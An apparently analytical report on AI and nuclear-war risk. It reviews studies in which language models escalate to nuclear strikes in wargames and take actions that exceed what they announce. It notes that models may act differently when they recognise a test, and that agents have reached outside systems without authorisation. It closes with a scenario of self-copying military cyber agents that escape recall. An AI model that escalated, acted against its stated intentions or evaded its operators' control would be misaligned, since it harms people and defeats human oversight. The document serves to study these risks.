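In February 2026, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* tested three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

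A turn had three phases:

1. *Reflection.* The model assessed the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility.
2. *Forecast.* It predicted the opponent's next action and gave its confidence in the prediction.
3. *Decision.* It announced a public signal and chose a private action, which did not have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Payne also simulated accidents by giving each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of being replaced with one up to three steps higher on the scale. The opponent saw the resulting action but was not told it was an accident.

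The table shows how often each model reached each level. Payne counts both sides of a model's game against itself, so each model has 14 results.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or more | Tactical threshold or more | Threat of a strategic strike or more | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 (100%) | 12 (86%) | 9 (64%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 (100%) | 11 (79%) | 4 (29%) | 1 (7%) |
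| GPT-5.2 | 13 (93%) | 9 (64%) | 5 (36%) | 2 (14%) |

Payne's label for the tactical column, "tactical use", overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. The column includes every action above the threshold, and two of those actions are only threats to destroy cities, though they rank higher on his scale than a tactical strike. Three times, a model made such a threat when neither side had used a nuclear weapon.

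Even when losing, no model chose any of the eight actions that Payne classes as de-escalation, which range from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return all its forces to their positions before the crisis, which happened 45 times in about 650 decisions. Many diplomats would call this a withdrawal too, so the finding is only that the models never gave up anything they had held at the start.

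After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent chose a milder action on the next turn only 25% of the time. The models also did not reliably do what they announced, especially when the stakes were high. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle of the scale, where nuclear strikes begin, its actions went further than announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust.

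### Deadlines and accidents

GPT-5.2's play varied most from one scenario to another. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It crossed the tactical threshold in one of the four games without a deadline and in all eight with one, a split that would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. In one game, it was losing a race for mineral deposits with no turns left. It wrote in its reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

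Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may behave very differently in another. That is a fair reading, but the games cannot show that deadlines caused the change in behaviour, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. In one, the leader read that the enemy was about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the leader read that the nation faced annihilation and that "all options must be considered". The texts of the open-ended scenarios did not mention nuclear weapons. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate time pressure from the rest of a scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate the effect of the deadline.

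GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war. In one game it chose a final nuclear warning, and in another it chose a campaign of tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned both into all-out attacks. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of the scenario that called for striking first. Given the same scenario in a game against Gemini, Claude noted that the intelligence had "significant gaps" and began by returning its forces to their starting positions.

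Claude's record of no full nuclear wars is partly luck. According to Payne, it threatened to destroy cities, two steps below full war, ten times. If each of those choices had carried a 10% chance of an accidental escalation, with jumps of one, two and three steps equally likely, there would have been about an even chance of at least one nuclear war. The sample is also small. Even without accidents, zero full wars in 14 results is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%, so it is too early to say that Claude would never choose full nuclear war.

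### The same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), a team from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested models with single questions instead of long games in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August. Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state to do one of five things: not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The other scenarios were about whether to build nuclear weapons, how strongly to oppose another country's nuclear programme, and whether to cooperate on arms control. The team put every question to eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

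In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, not use. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. A model's answers about escalation poorly predicted its answers on other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

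A single answer is weak evidence of what a model will recommend. When Jensen and colleagues repeated the questions, all five of a model's answers agreed on only 43% of escalation questions. On 24% (42% for DeepSeek), the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that lets a model's output vary. A stricter setting would probably make the answers more consistent, but it would not make them better. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often.

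How often models recommended a nuclear option depended more on which country they were advising than on added warnings about national survival. They recommended one in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Adding warnings that described a threat to the state's existence and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only three models. The differences between countries are not necessarily errors, because a good adviser would know, for instance, that Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

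GPT-5.2 appears in both studies, but it crossed the tactical threshold in most of Payne's games and rarely recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. Part of the gap comes from how the studies count. A model that chose nuclear use 2% of the time, independently on each turn, would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns. The rest must come from other differences, such as crises that build over many turns, rules that reward the more forceful side, and the fact that Payne counts some threats as tactical use.

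### English and Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether translating a prompt would change a model's decision. Nine models were given the last turn of a fictional contest over a resource called oranium. Each model advised Alpha, which had already armed its nuclear weapons. Its rival, Beta, had none and could not retaliate. A launch would destroy Beta and win the game at once. In the three scenarios, Alpha was losing badly, level with Beta, or so far ahead that it would win without launching.

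Touchent asked each question 30 times in each of four languages. The table gives the launch rates in English and Japanese for five of the models.

| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
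| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

The Claude models launched less often in Japanese, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro when Alpha was winning. Other languages sometimes raised the launch rate. In the level scenario, Claude Opus never launched in English but launched 30% of the time in Portuguese. Gemini 3.1 Pro always launched in French and Portuguese when it was winning. Three of the four models missing from the table, like GPT-5.2, launched nearly every time in every language.

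Claude Opus had translated the prompts, and the Japanese version might have been gentler than the English. Touchent checked this by keeping the English prompt and telling Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. When Alpha was winning, the launch rate was 93% with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese reasoning, so translation cannot explain the whole effect. Without any instruction about reasoning, however, the English prompt had led to launches only 40% of the time. Telling the model to reason in English more than doubled the rate, even though it would presumably have reasoned in English anyway.

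With 30 runs, the individual percentages are imprecise. A measured rate of 40% is consistent with a true rate between about 23% and 59%, and zero launches with a true rate of up to about 10%. But the drop from 93% to 37% is far too large to be chance.

It is less clear why Japanese has this effect. Claude Sonnet's Japanese answers mentioned considerations such as moral cost and civilian lives more often than its English ones, although the prompt did not mention them. Touchent suggests that the model learned associations with Hiroshima and Nagasaki from Japanese texts, and that these influence its reasoning. This is plausible, but Touchent could not inspect the training data, and only one of 8,646 answers named Hiroshima.

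### Playing to win

In Payne's game, the side that takes the more forceful action usually gains territory, and deaths don't affect any score. A leader who orders full nuclear war can still win unless both sides choose it on the same turn. Conceding loses territory and brings no direct reward, so a player trying to win would rarely do it. The models' failure to concede may therefore show only that they were playing the game as designed.

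Touchent deliberately made the incentive even stronger. The prompt told the model that its leadership expected it "to WIN", and launching guaranteed victory at no risk. In one of its Japanese answers, GPT-5.2 justified a launch partly by noting that the game attached no penalty to it. A real adviser who ignored millions of deaths because the briefing left them out would be dangerously bad at the job. But it is hard to tell from such an answer whether a model would give the same advice in a real crisis or had only worked out the best move in a game.

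A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation, but the countries were named after colours, so a model could easily have guessed. Touchent instead called the exercise an academic simulation, because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model that recognises a test might play more aggressively because no one can die, or more cautiously because it has learned in training what safety testers like to see. Researchers could help to measure the effect by giving a model the same crisis once as a game and once as an apparently real request, though they would have little to compare if it refused to answer the second version.

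A fixed list of actions can also distort the results. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which the original list did not offer. This weakens the finding that GLM declined to cooperate in 72% of its arms-control answers. The original list seems less misleading for escalation, because most models kept to it.

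The most serious omission is a comparison with people. The benchmark and Touchent's study have no human baseline, and Payne compares the models mainly with history. Real leaders have not used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but they were not playing a game for points, and people given Payne's rules and scenarios might also launch. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with experts. Payne summarises their finding as models being "significantly more aggressive" than the people, but the original wording, which Touchent quotes, is that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emery of other kinds of software, which found that wargames that relied heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use. Emery's explanation was that the computer models gave too little weight to the non-material costs of war, which would apply well to the games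 of 2026.

### From games to advice

It is well established that language models escalate in games. Four groups of researchers have found this with different models and rules, although the amount of escalation varies enormously. Winning a game is weak evidence that a model would give escalatory advice to a real government. Payne's models acted as leaders with full authority, whereas those in the benchmark and in Touchent's study recommended an action to someone else.

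The benchmark offers better evidence about the advice models give, because its scenarios draw on research into real crises and do not reward winning. Its results suggest models recommend nuclear threats fairly readily and nuclear use very rarely. Even these rates may be too high, since a threat can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. But without answers from experts, nobody can say whether recommending nuclear options in 8% or 23% of cases is excessive. In some scenarios, a threat may be the least dangerous choice.

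A government would also use a model differently. Its staff could ask open questions, supply intelligence reports, and tell the model to list the arguments against an attack. The developer or the armed forces might have changed the model's instructions or removed some of its refusals. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system as an organisation has set it up, because the instructions, documents and tools can change its answers. That seems essential given Touchent's experiment, in which one sentence about the language of reasoning changed the launch rate by more than 50 points.

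The existing results also give little basis for predicting how newer models would behave. Every model in these studies was available by 1 March 2026, and companies have released others since. More capable models were not consistently more restrained. Within the Claude family, the larger Opus was more restrained than the smaller Haiku when the two sides were level, but in English it launched nine times as often as Haiku when Alpha was losing.

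### Would anyone follow the advice?

None of the crisis simulations above gave a model's advice to people and measured what they did with it. Jensen and colleagues leave this to future research. The nearest evidence comes from the simpler tests of US Army cadets and Israeli military personnel, and neither group deferred readily to software. Neither result suggests that leaders would go to nuclear war because a model recommended it. A president would have more time than the cadets, many human advisers and a very strong reason to hesitate.

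A suitable experiment would put several groups of experienced officials through the same simulated crisis. Some groups would have a language model as an adviser, some a human expert and some no adviser. The researchers would vary whether the advice favoured escalation and compare the officials' decisions before and after receiving it. The experiment would also show whether people correct a model's worst suggestions, and whether a nuclear threat seems more acceptable to them once it appears on a list of options.

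Leaders may follow a model's advice without knowing it. The false report about the Chinese cargo ship, as CNN's sources described it, did not look like a chatbot's work. A model that drafted a president's options could also influence the decision unnoticed by leaving one out, even if it recommended nothing.

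## How could AI change the risk of nuclear war?

AI is more likely to change the risk of nuclear war by influencing leaders' decisions than by deciding on a launch itself, which no state is known to allow and few seem to want. It could affect what leaders believe about an attack, how long they have to respond, and whether they expect their own weapons to survive.

Even a small change in the risk of nuclear war matters because such a war could kill so many people. Maas and colleagues cite an American war plan from 1962 that would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet bloc and China. Smoke from burning cities could also cool the climate. By one estimate, a limited nuclear exchange could cut American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests by 20–40% for five years and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Scientists still dispute the climate models behind such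 figures.

### From sensor to launch order

In the American system of nuclear command and control, infrared satellites first detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile. Ground radars detect the missile several minutes later, once it has climbed above their horizon. Officers at a warning centre judge whether the satellite and radar data agree and brief the president, who can choose from prepared attack options. Staff then send a coded order, and crews in launch control centres or submarines check that it is genuine before they fire. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, but one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner.

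The leaders of France, Russia and the United States can order a nuclear launch alone, while China may require a collective decision, according to a June 2025 report on AI and nuclear escalation by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning, before enemy warheads land. China and India usually store warheads apart from their launchers, which gives them more time to discover a mistake.

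According to the European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), the five largest nuclear powers already use older AI techniques in their nuclear command systems, but deep learning, the method behind today's image detectors and language models, would cause larger problems.

A person can catch a warning system's error, as Stanislav Petrov did in September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. According to War on the Rocks, he doubted the report because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles and the early-warning radars had not detected them. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently caused the false alarm.

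The Petrov case, often cited as proof that nuclear decisions need human judgement, is equally good evidence for a second sensor. A simple program that waited for the radars would also have concluded that the alarm was false. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have found the mistake themselves. But he also doubted the warning because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that judgement came from a general understanding of war that the warning system did not have.

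Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could make nuclear escalation more likely: automated decisions, shorter decision time, AI in connected systems, false information, cyberattack, and wider effects on deterrence.

### Letting a machine decide

An automated system could authorise a nuclear launch itself, or only choose targets and plan the attack after a leader has ordered one. The closest known precedent for automated launch is the Soviet system Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which officers could switch on during a crisis. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then could not communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

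Perimeter was therefore only partly automatic. A false satellite alarm alone could not have triggered it, because it required an explosion. It may have made a hasty launch less likely, since Soviet leaders could wait for proof of an attack, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. But a single explosion that cut communications could have met its conditions without an American attack, and the officer in the bunker would have had few ways to check whether there had been one.

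In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an AI system to guarantee nuclear retaliation. They argued that stealthy and very fast missiles might otherwise destroy the command system before a president could respond. A reply in War on the Rocks called such a system "a recipe for disaster" and said the proposal overestimated both the threat and what future automation could do.

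Automation bias could weaken human supervision of AI in nuclear systems. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes pilots who said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they trusted it anyway, and afterwards claimed to have seen supporting evidence that did not exist. An officer supervising a launch system could make the same mistake and sincerely report that he had checked for other evidence.

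There are also technical obstacles. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that there are no data from a nuclear war to train a system on, and that an enemy could try to manipulate its inputs. Engineers could train the system on simulations, but nobody could check whether those resembled a real attack.

### Are automated threats more believable?

A government might automate a nuclear launch to frighten an opponent. Threats against a nuclear-armed country are hard to make believable because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. Thomas Schelling compared such contests to two drivers racing towards each other, where one can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Handing the launch decision to a computer might work in the same way, because the launch would no longer depend on a leader's willingness to risk retaliation.

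Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with British participants. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to attack its forces with missiles or aircraft. All participants first read a vague warning. In the second version of the warning, Russia explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon, and either Vladimir Putin or a computer would decide whether to use it.

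In the first survey, of 800 people in 2023, 35% thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after NATO ignored the vague warning, and 56% thought so after it ignored the explicit threats. People who read about the automated version put the chance of a launch about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying Russia (20% compared with 11%).

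The first survey may have exaggerated the effect of automation because it told participants that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from later versions, one of which they gave to 117 members of Parliament in 2024. The politicians were nine percentage points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, but they did not find the threat more believable. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates because the technology was unfamiliar and nobody can bargain with a computer. That is possible, but nine points out of 117 people is only ten or eleven politicians.

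Every version also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat. A real government would find it much harder to confirm a rival's threat, because the rival would not share the source code and might be bluffing. Perimeter could not have had this effect while it remained secret. An automated threat also gives its target less reason to concede, because a faulty sensor might trigger a launch even if the target obeys.

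The surveys are reasonable evidence that automation can make a threat somewhat more frightening, but not that a prime minister would abandon an ally because of it. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". They also found that explicit nuclear threats made the public more hostile to Russia and more supportive of military spending, so a government that made such threats might soon face a better-armed opponent.

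### Minutes and false alarms

Even if nobody used AI in nuclear command, it could speed up conventional attacks and leave leaders less time to judge whether their nuclear forces were in danger. Maas and colleagues add that leaders may rush because they believe a rival's AI is fast, whether or not it is. SIPRI expects the danger to be greatest for states that can launch on warning.

AI could also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a warning of attack leaves ten minutes to respond, and officers spend four of them comparing satellite and radar data. Software that did this in one minute would give the president nine minutes instead of six. But the president gains nothing if the armed forces use the extra three minutes for another briefing, or if an enemy's faster weapons shorten the warning time by as much.

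AI could make communication and early warning more reliable, according to NTI, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. It could also monitor equipment for faults during a crisis. In 1979 a test scenario entered live American warning computers and appeared as a massive Soviet attack. Software that checked where the data came from might have caught the error quickly. Rautenbach (2022) argues in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* that machine learning could reduce human error when it matters most, but that its own flaws could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

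How much a better sensor helps depends on how people respond to it. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in a million. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 peaceful day in 10,000. When it raises an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is about

0.99 × 0.000001 / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

If engineers cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 1 day in 100,000, the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 9%. An alarm then deserves more attention than before, but about ten out of eleven are still false.

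The table adds an invented chance that leaders launch after an alarm.

| Warning system | Time between false alarms | Chance an alarm is real | Leaders launch after | Time between mistaken launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 years | 1% | 0.1% of alarms | 27,000 years |
| Improved, same caution | 270 years | 9% | 0.1% of alarms | 270,000 years |
| Improved, less caution | 270 years | 9% | 2% of alarms | 14,000 years |

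In the last row, false alarms are ten times rarer, but leaders are 20 times as likely to act on an alarm, so mistaken launches double. Such a response would be an overreaction, because an alarm is only about nine times as likely to be real. If leaders became nine times as likely to act, mistaken launches would fall slightly. But overreaction is plausible, because people tend to check a consistently accurate aid less carefully.

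A crisis changes the chance that an alarm is real much more than a better sensor does. If the daily chance of attack rises to 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the original system has a 91% chance of being real. Officers would be right to take it far more seriously, but a crisis is also when a false alarm would be most likely to start a war. Crises may also produce more false alarms, because both sides move their forces and test their equipment.

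Adding an independent second sensor helps more than a tenfold improvement to the first. If satellites and radars each meet the original standard, and alarms count only when both systems raise them on the same day, such an alarm has about a 99% chance of being real, even in peacetime. This works only if the two systems fail for different reasons, which is less likely if one AI model interprets the data from both. The safest use of AI in warning may therefore be as an extra check that can cast doubt on an alarm but cannot confirm one by itself.

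### Systems connected to nuclear weapons

A state can keep AI out of its nuclear command system and still depend on it elsewhere. Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae, whom Maas and colleagues quote, distinguish the direct effects of putting new technology into command systems and weapons from the indirect effects of putting it into "more peripheral systems". These systems might include an electrical grid, the computers that supply intelligence, or vehicles that carry or guard warheads.

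AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if it isn't connected to a nuclear system. For example, software that balances a power grid might cut the supply to a radar station during a heatwave, leaving the radar without power for the two minutes its generator takes to start. The crew would normally report a power failure, but during a crisis a commander might wonder whether an enemy had disabled the radar just before an attack. A safety review of nuclear computers could easily miss the grid software.

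Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment. SIPRI notes that American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, and that Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. An AI targeting system that selected an Iskander battery as a conventional threat might also be selecting part of Russia's nuclear force.

According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bases for nuclear-capable bombers and against an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerial attacks to which it might respond with nuclear weapons, but Russia did not respond to these strikes that way. This suggests that damage to part of a nuclear force does not automatically lead to nuclear use. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think the strikes were preparation for a nuclear attack.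 Similar strikes by the United States would look much more threatening.

### False information and cyberattacks

Leaders base decisions about nuclear weapons partly on intelligence reports, news and messages from other governments. AI can convincingly forge all three. A third party could circulate a fake recording of a president ordering an attack to try to provoke a war between two rivals. Marina Favaro, whose work Maas and colleagues discuss, points out that technologies can also improve the information leaders receive, or shorten the time they have to assess it.

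A government can mislead itself through its choice of data for a computer model, even if none of the data is forged. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. This contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. A more powerful model would be no safer if officials chose its data in the same way.

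SIPRI argues that AI is much better at predicting physical events than at reading intentions. Software can calculate where a missile will land from its speed and course, but in a crisis leaders often need to know whether a rival means to attack or is bluffing. A president who has repeatedly seen the software predict missile paths correctly may give too much weight to its assessment of a rival's intentions.

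Cyberattacks could do more direct damage by disabling warning systems, feeding them false data or blocking a launch order. Disconnecting computers from the internet does not fully protect them. The Stuxnet attack, which Schwartz and Horowitz attribute to the United States and Israel, reached a disconnected Iranian nuclear facility. In 2023 Maas and colleagues found no evidence that states systematically used AI-enabled cyber weapons. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 suggests that AI has since become much more useful to attackers, although spying on ordinary networks is very different from breaking into a nuclear command system.

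Schwartz and Horowitz also describe wargames that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. The danger may be greatest if a government believes it can prevent retaliation, because a first strike then looks less suicidal. The target cannot easily tell whether an intruder in its command system is spying or preparing to disable its weapons, and may decide to launch while it still can.

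Defenders can use AI too, for instance to search their own command systems for weaknesses. Maas and colleagues think it is unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Defenders have the advantage that they can test their own systems in peacetime and fix the weaknesses they find.

### Finding missiles and submarines

Nuclear deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Many states protect it by putting missiles on trucks or submarines that are hard to find. AI could help an enemy find them by scanning far more satellite images than analysts can, linking the images to radar tracks and intercepted signals, and learning how launchers usually move. It could also pick out faint submarine noises or steer uncrewed boats that follow submarines. *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* (Tamburrini, 2023) lists uncrewed vessels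 that trail missile submarines among the new nuclear risks.

A successful search for a rival's nuclear weapons would give both sides more reason to strike first. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* points out that a mistaken belief that weapons are vulnerable can be just as dangerous, so even research that encourages this belief could do harm. Maas and colleagues add that drones sent only to watch nuclear forces may look like scouts for an attack.

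Submarines are hard to find for physical reasons that better software cannot remove. Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves, so searchers rely mainly on sound. Modern missile submarines are very quiet, and layers of warmer and colder water bend their sound away from listeners. AI can separate a faint signal from background noise, but only if the signal reaches a sensor. A submarine moving at nine kilometres an hour could be anywhere within roughly 150,000 square kilometres a day after a tracker loses it.

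A small drone following a submarine would need enough speed and energy to keep up for weeks. If it used active sonar, which sends out sound and listens for the echo, it would reveal its position. The submarine's navy could then jam it, divert it with a decoy, or catch it in a net.

Missile trucks are easier to see than submarines, but they can hide in tunnels or under nets, and clouds block ordinary cameras. Radar works through clouds, but each radar satellite passes over a given area only briefly. During the half-hour flight of an incoming missile, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could reach anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres, if the roads allow it. To hit the truck, the attacker would need to keep tracking it and redirect the missile in flight. Armies can also build decoys, and Maas and colleagues report an argument that good images for training AI to recognise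 mobile launchers will remain scarce.

### Would enough weapons survive?

An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons, because even a few could kill millions of people. Suppose the attacker can find and destroy each launcher with 95% probability, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is about 60% with ten launchers and about 0.6% with 100, where five would survive on average. The defender would be worse off if one discovery, such as a way to read its military communications, exposed many launchers at once.

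This fits SIPRI's conclusion that large and varied arsenals should remain relatively secure for now, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. SIPRI also thinks China's nuclear build-up is probably related to fears about American conventional weapons, which SIPRI expects to become more autonomous. Schwartz and Horowitz project that China's arsenal will grow from about 600 warheads today to around 1,500 by 2035. More warheads could make China less afraid of a first strike but its rivals more afraid, so AI could contribute to an arms race even if it never helps anyone locate submarines.

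*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives a related reason for optimism. States confident that they can retaliate appear less likely to use AI in dangerous ways, because they have less need to gain a few minutes or guarantee an automatic response. The argument offers less reassurance about countries with small arsenals, which have the strongest reasons to automate and often have fewer sensors with which to check a warning.

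Sceptics have a strong case that AI will not soon let the United States or Russia disarm the other. Their case is weaker against the other ways AI could raise the risk of nuclear war. For example, a president with a secure submarine force has good reason to wait after an alarm, but could still believe a false one.

### Pledges of human control

Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to SIPRI. France, Britain and the United States did so jointly in 2022. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over these decisions. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025, cited by AI Frontiers, calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

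In 2025 Mexico proposed a broader text at the United Nations. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* reports that it warned of distorted decisions and a higher risk of accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text in November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly then adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The resolution demands that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, humans control and oversee command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.

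Six of the nine states that voted against the resolution have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Three of these had already promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control, so their votes do not show that they want machines to launch missiles. They may have objected to other parts of the text or to having the Assembly set the rules. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

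On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons also called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference.

The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention the software that detects an attack, estimates its size or ranks the president's options. It also leaves open the use of AI to hunt submarines or attack command networks. Another gap concerns weapons such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously after launch. A person could order its launch and then have no part in what it does.

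None of these pledges includes inspections. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding treaty against automated launch that countries would also write into domestic law, but they accept that checking compliance might be impossible. A software change could allow a computer that had only shown recommendations to an officer to send the order itself. SIPRI recommends measures that a state could adopt alone, such as approval by several people at each critical point, cross-checks between separate sources, and training in how to challenge AI advice. A state that plans to launch within minutes has little time for several approvals or cross-checks.

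## Could military AI escape its operators' control or give a few people too much power?

Governments that promise to keep humans in control of weapons assume that the machines will obey and that the right people will give the orders. These assumptions could fail in three ways. Operators could *lose control* of a system that pursues goals they did not intend or ignores an order to stop. An enemy could *hijack* a system that still follows orders. Or a small group on the system's own side could use an obedient system to *seize power* unconstitutionally.

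### Cyber agents that nobody can recall

Most accounts of losing control of AI start with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that something much weaker would be enough. The two researchers, at the Australian National University, are worried about military cyber agents, AI systems that plan and carry out attacks on computer networks without human direction. Their argument has four premises:

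1. AI can already do most of the work of a cyberattack, so building an agent that does all of it is mainly a matter of joining the parts together.
2. States will want such agents, will aim them at power, fuel and water supplies, and will field them before testing them properly.
3. An agent could copy itself onto machines in many countries, and the copies could replace any that defenders remove.
4. Nobody could then recall the agent or be sure of having removed it, and it might go on attacking services that people need to stay alive.

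The claim about what AI can do has the best evidence. Dubber and Lazar found AI tools for every stage in a standard seven-stage description of a cyberattack except the last, in which the attacker decides what to do inside the network and does it. They acknowledged that there was no public evidence of a fully autonomous agent in use. Five months later, Anthropic disclosed the spying campaign that used Claude. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents under test had reached outside systems without authorisation.

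Those incidents show that an agent can cross a boundary its supervisors meant it to stay behind, but not that it could keep running after its developer shut down the computers it was using. None of the agents was a military weapon. Armed forces might contain an agent better, for instance by testing it on a closed network. But a military agent might be more dangerous, because its makers would have trained it to break into systems and removed the refusals that commercial models have.

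Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why states would build such agents. A state could use them to coerce a rival by threatening its electricity or water. An agent could also act as a "cyber dead hand" for small powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons, retaliating if an attack destroyed its government. But a government that wants to coerce a rival must be able to call the attack off, because otherwise the rival gains nothing by giving in. Only the dead hand needs an agent that carries on without its makers, and no state has publicly claimed to have one. This part of the argument is mostly an analogy with nuclear deterrence.

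Whether an agent could escape for good depends on how fast it spreads and how fast defenders find it. If each copy makes *r* new copies a week, and defenders then remove a share *d* of the total, the number of copies is multiplied each week by

(1 + r)(1 − d)

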